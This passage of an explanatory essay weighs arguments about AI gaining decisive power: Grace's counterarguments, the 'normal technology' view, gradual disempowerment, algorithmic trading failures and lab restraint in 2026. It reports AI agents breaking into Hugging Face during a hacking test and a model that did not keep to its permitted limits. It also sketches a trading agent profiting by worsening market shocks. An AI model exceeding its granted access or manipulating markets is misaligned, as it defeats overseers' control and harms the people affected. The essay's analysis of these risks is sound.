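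On this account, a system twice as clever as any person would buy its technology from the same suppliers as everyone else, so its technology would not be twice as good. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, working on it.

If the project took three years, it used 300,000 years of work. One machine that did the work of ten people would need 30,000 years to finish it. But 100,000 copies of that machine would need less than four months, if they could divide the work perfectly and nobody had to wait for factories. Grace's argument is therefore much stronger against a single brilliant machine than against a company with enough chips to run a very large number of copies. She accepts that the total amount of machine thinking matters, and she guesses that AI systems would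 be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating.

Grace also questions how much intelligence adds. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. Many tasks leave little room to improve on what people already achieve. Forks may already be 95% as good as they can get, and the weather may be too chaotic for any system to forecast much further ahead. In a courtroom, an incredible prosecutor might face an incredible defence lawyer, with no change in the outcome.

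The two sides in a courtroom stay evenly matched only if both have the machine. In a contest, a slightly better competitor can take most of the prize, so a system might need only a small advantage to ruin its rivals. A reader of Grace's essay argued that in business, an AI system that was only a little better could outcompete most people almost at once. Grace also thinks people differ substantially in ability. If they didn't, the income figures would be weak evidence about machines. In chess, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best players from the worst, while the gap between amateur play and random moves may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800.

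Her objection about tools is that they keep making people more capable. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person with the image software of late 2022. Grace expects the agent's advantage to matter most in brief, fast, unimportant tasks. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head can use the skill all day in shops, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to find a calculator. People with tools might therefore remain competitive in advanced science while agents took over work that needs quick responses. Another of her readers replied that if an AI system is better than a person, then two AI systems will beat a person and an AI system. This happened within about a decade in advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers.

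Ownership is a further obstacle for a machine that wanted power for itself. AI systems don't receive wages, vote or own property, so their owners collect what they earn. If competition did produce a decisive advantage, a company or a state would probably hold it first.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that earlier work already answers Grace's points or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but does not see how to call it overwhelmingly likely.

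### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from power instead. In a passage from their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split "intelligence" into capability and power. For instance, a legal program that writes a flawless argument has no power over the case if the court won't accept its documents.

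Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design. For this reason, they do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. Their example of an outside limit is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous costs of not replacing it. Cleverer software alone would not fix that, because many organisations have to agree on a change. They also think it is not particularly hard for people to keep AI under control without first giving it human values.

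Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to leave people far behind in relatively few real-world tasks. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objects that evolution never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability comes more from training and tools than from biology, so better AI can improve people's performance too.

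The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money. Many donors are glad to have given, so the result doesn't quite show persuasion against self-interest, but the margin over trained people is large. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more broadly that AI's effects may arrive gradually even if AI is unlike earlier technologies, and it rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

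Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point still holds despite this evidence, because a persuasive program needs an audience and a budget. But their point assumes that people control access, and an AI system could take access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. That is very far from world domination, but external security rules were not enough to stop the agents. People could also grant a system access because they found it profitable.

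### Handing over one decision at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop that possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They don't assume a single winner, a sudden jump in ability or an AI system that plots against anyone. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. For example, a state that raises most of its revenue from data centres can ignore a strike without losing much revenue.

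Suppose two insurers each earn $100 million a year, and each could let an AI system settle claims without human review. If only one does so, it cuts its premiums, wins customers and earns $120 million, while its rival earns $80 million. If both do so, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, and each earns $100 million again. If either then brought back human reviewers while its rival did not, it would earn $20 million a year less. The insurers would then face the same choice about pricing, hiring and investment.

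Finance has the conditions for a competitive edge to become decisive. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, expect that once some institutions cut costs with AI, cautious rivals will have little choice but to follow. Hall describes how one human job in trading disappeared. Early in his career, traders competed to react first to US employment figures. Faster programs earned more and attracted more capital, and he says no sensible person now expects to make money systematically by doing that job.

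That handover did not leave traders powerless, because their firms still own the programs and can switch them off. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about many handovers that reinforce each other. Companies with AI workforces could lobby for laws that suit them, while people who no longer earn wages would have less money to resist with. The argument is weakest on timing, because people still vote and own shares while the change is under way, and they could tax AI labour or require a person to make certain decisions. They would have to notice the trend early and, in industries that compete across borders, persuade other countries to do the same.

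### Knight Capital and the flash crash

A program with enough access can do great harm without any intelligence. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 is the clearest case, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained its causes in a 2013 order.

Knight was updating the software that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. The update reused an old software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When trading opened on August 1, the switch turned on the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer had a working check on how much of an order it had already filled, so it kept buying and selling.

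While handling 212 customer orders, the software made more than 4 million trades in 154 shares over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares, and it lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, its staff had received 97 automatic emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which turned on Power Peg there too.

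The flash crash of May 6, 2010, spread across the whole US market. According to a report that September by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm began selling 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

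High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them with one another. That raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though few buyers had appeared who would hold the contracts for long. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Share indices that were already down more than 4% on the day fell another 5% or 6% within minutes. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

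At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's software automatically paused futures trading for five seconds, which helped to end the fall in futures prices. They began to recover soon after trading restarted, and by about 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices. The causes of the crash remain in dispute. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home near London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash.

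Regulators responded by slowing markets down when prices moved sharply. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, trading across the whole US market has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, which happened four times in March 2020. A halt gives slow systems, including people, time to work out whether a price makes sense. Regulators also required brokers to check orders before sending them. The SEC found that Knight's checks were inadequate and fined it $12 million.

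### Trading agents that learn

Power Peg repeated the same error until somebody stopped it. Hall worries about future programs that learn from data and could make a market shock worse. He imagines one called "Val" that estimates what assets are worth and another called "Flo" that predicts what other traders will do.

Val could make markets more efficient in calm periods and more fragile in a crisis. If one design earned the most, capital would flow to it and its copies, and many firms would respond to a shock in the same way. Hall compares this to the 1990s, when banks and funds hired mathematicians to pursue similar trades. The hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel prize winners, almost collapsed in 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. Human traders all understand the market only partly, and their diversity may help protect it.

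Flo might discover that it earns most when prices swing wildly. It would then have a reason to make a shock worse, and its owner might see no sign of this on an ordinary day. Human traders can have the same motive, and regulators already punish them for acting on it.

Learning from experience may not prepare either program for a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann note that a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last. They describe institutions as pursuing profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other. A program would therefore have very little data about the days that matter most.

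Hall wants firms to test such programs against each other in simulated markets, train them on the regulators' rules, and keep loss limits and an off switch. A less dangerous option, which he understands some firms already use, is to let deep learning search for trading signals and then build those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. This hybrid system separates the part that learns from the part that places orders. Knight's experience suggests that the simpler programs need careful checks too.

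### Restraint in 2026

The pressure to hand over decisions would matter less if companies held back when a system looked dangerous, as some did in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of August. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do.

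This fits an argument in Grace's essay that untrustworthy systems make poor employees. A firm loses some of the value of a capable agent if it can't be sure the agent will do only what it's told. A company that distrusts its systems can therefore have a selfish reason to hold back, even if rivals are close behind.

The decision was also easier because OpenAI had other models to sell. It released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, and customers could already buy GPT-6 Astra. Its revenue was still growing quickly. In September it also said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. That was a greater sacrifice than delaying a release, because during a delay a laboratory can still use the unreleased model to help develop its successor.

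Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three forms of restraint in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12: outside evaluators inside laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company can admit evaluators whatever its rivals do, but if it slows down alone, it risks losing customers to them. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. On thezvi's reading of its share filing, the company's core business plan is still to use AI to improve AI.

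A few days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. On September 29, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

A laboratory that is six months ahead can pause development for almost six months and still be first, while one that is level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it pauses. Anthropic changed its safety policy in line with this in February. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.
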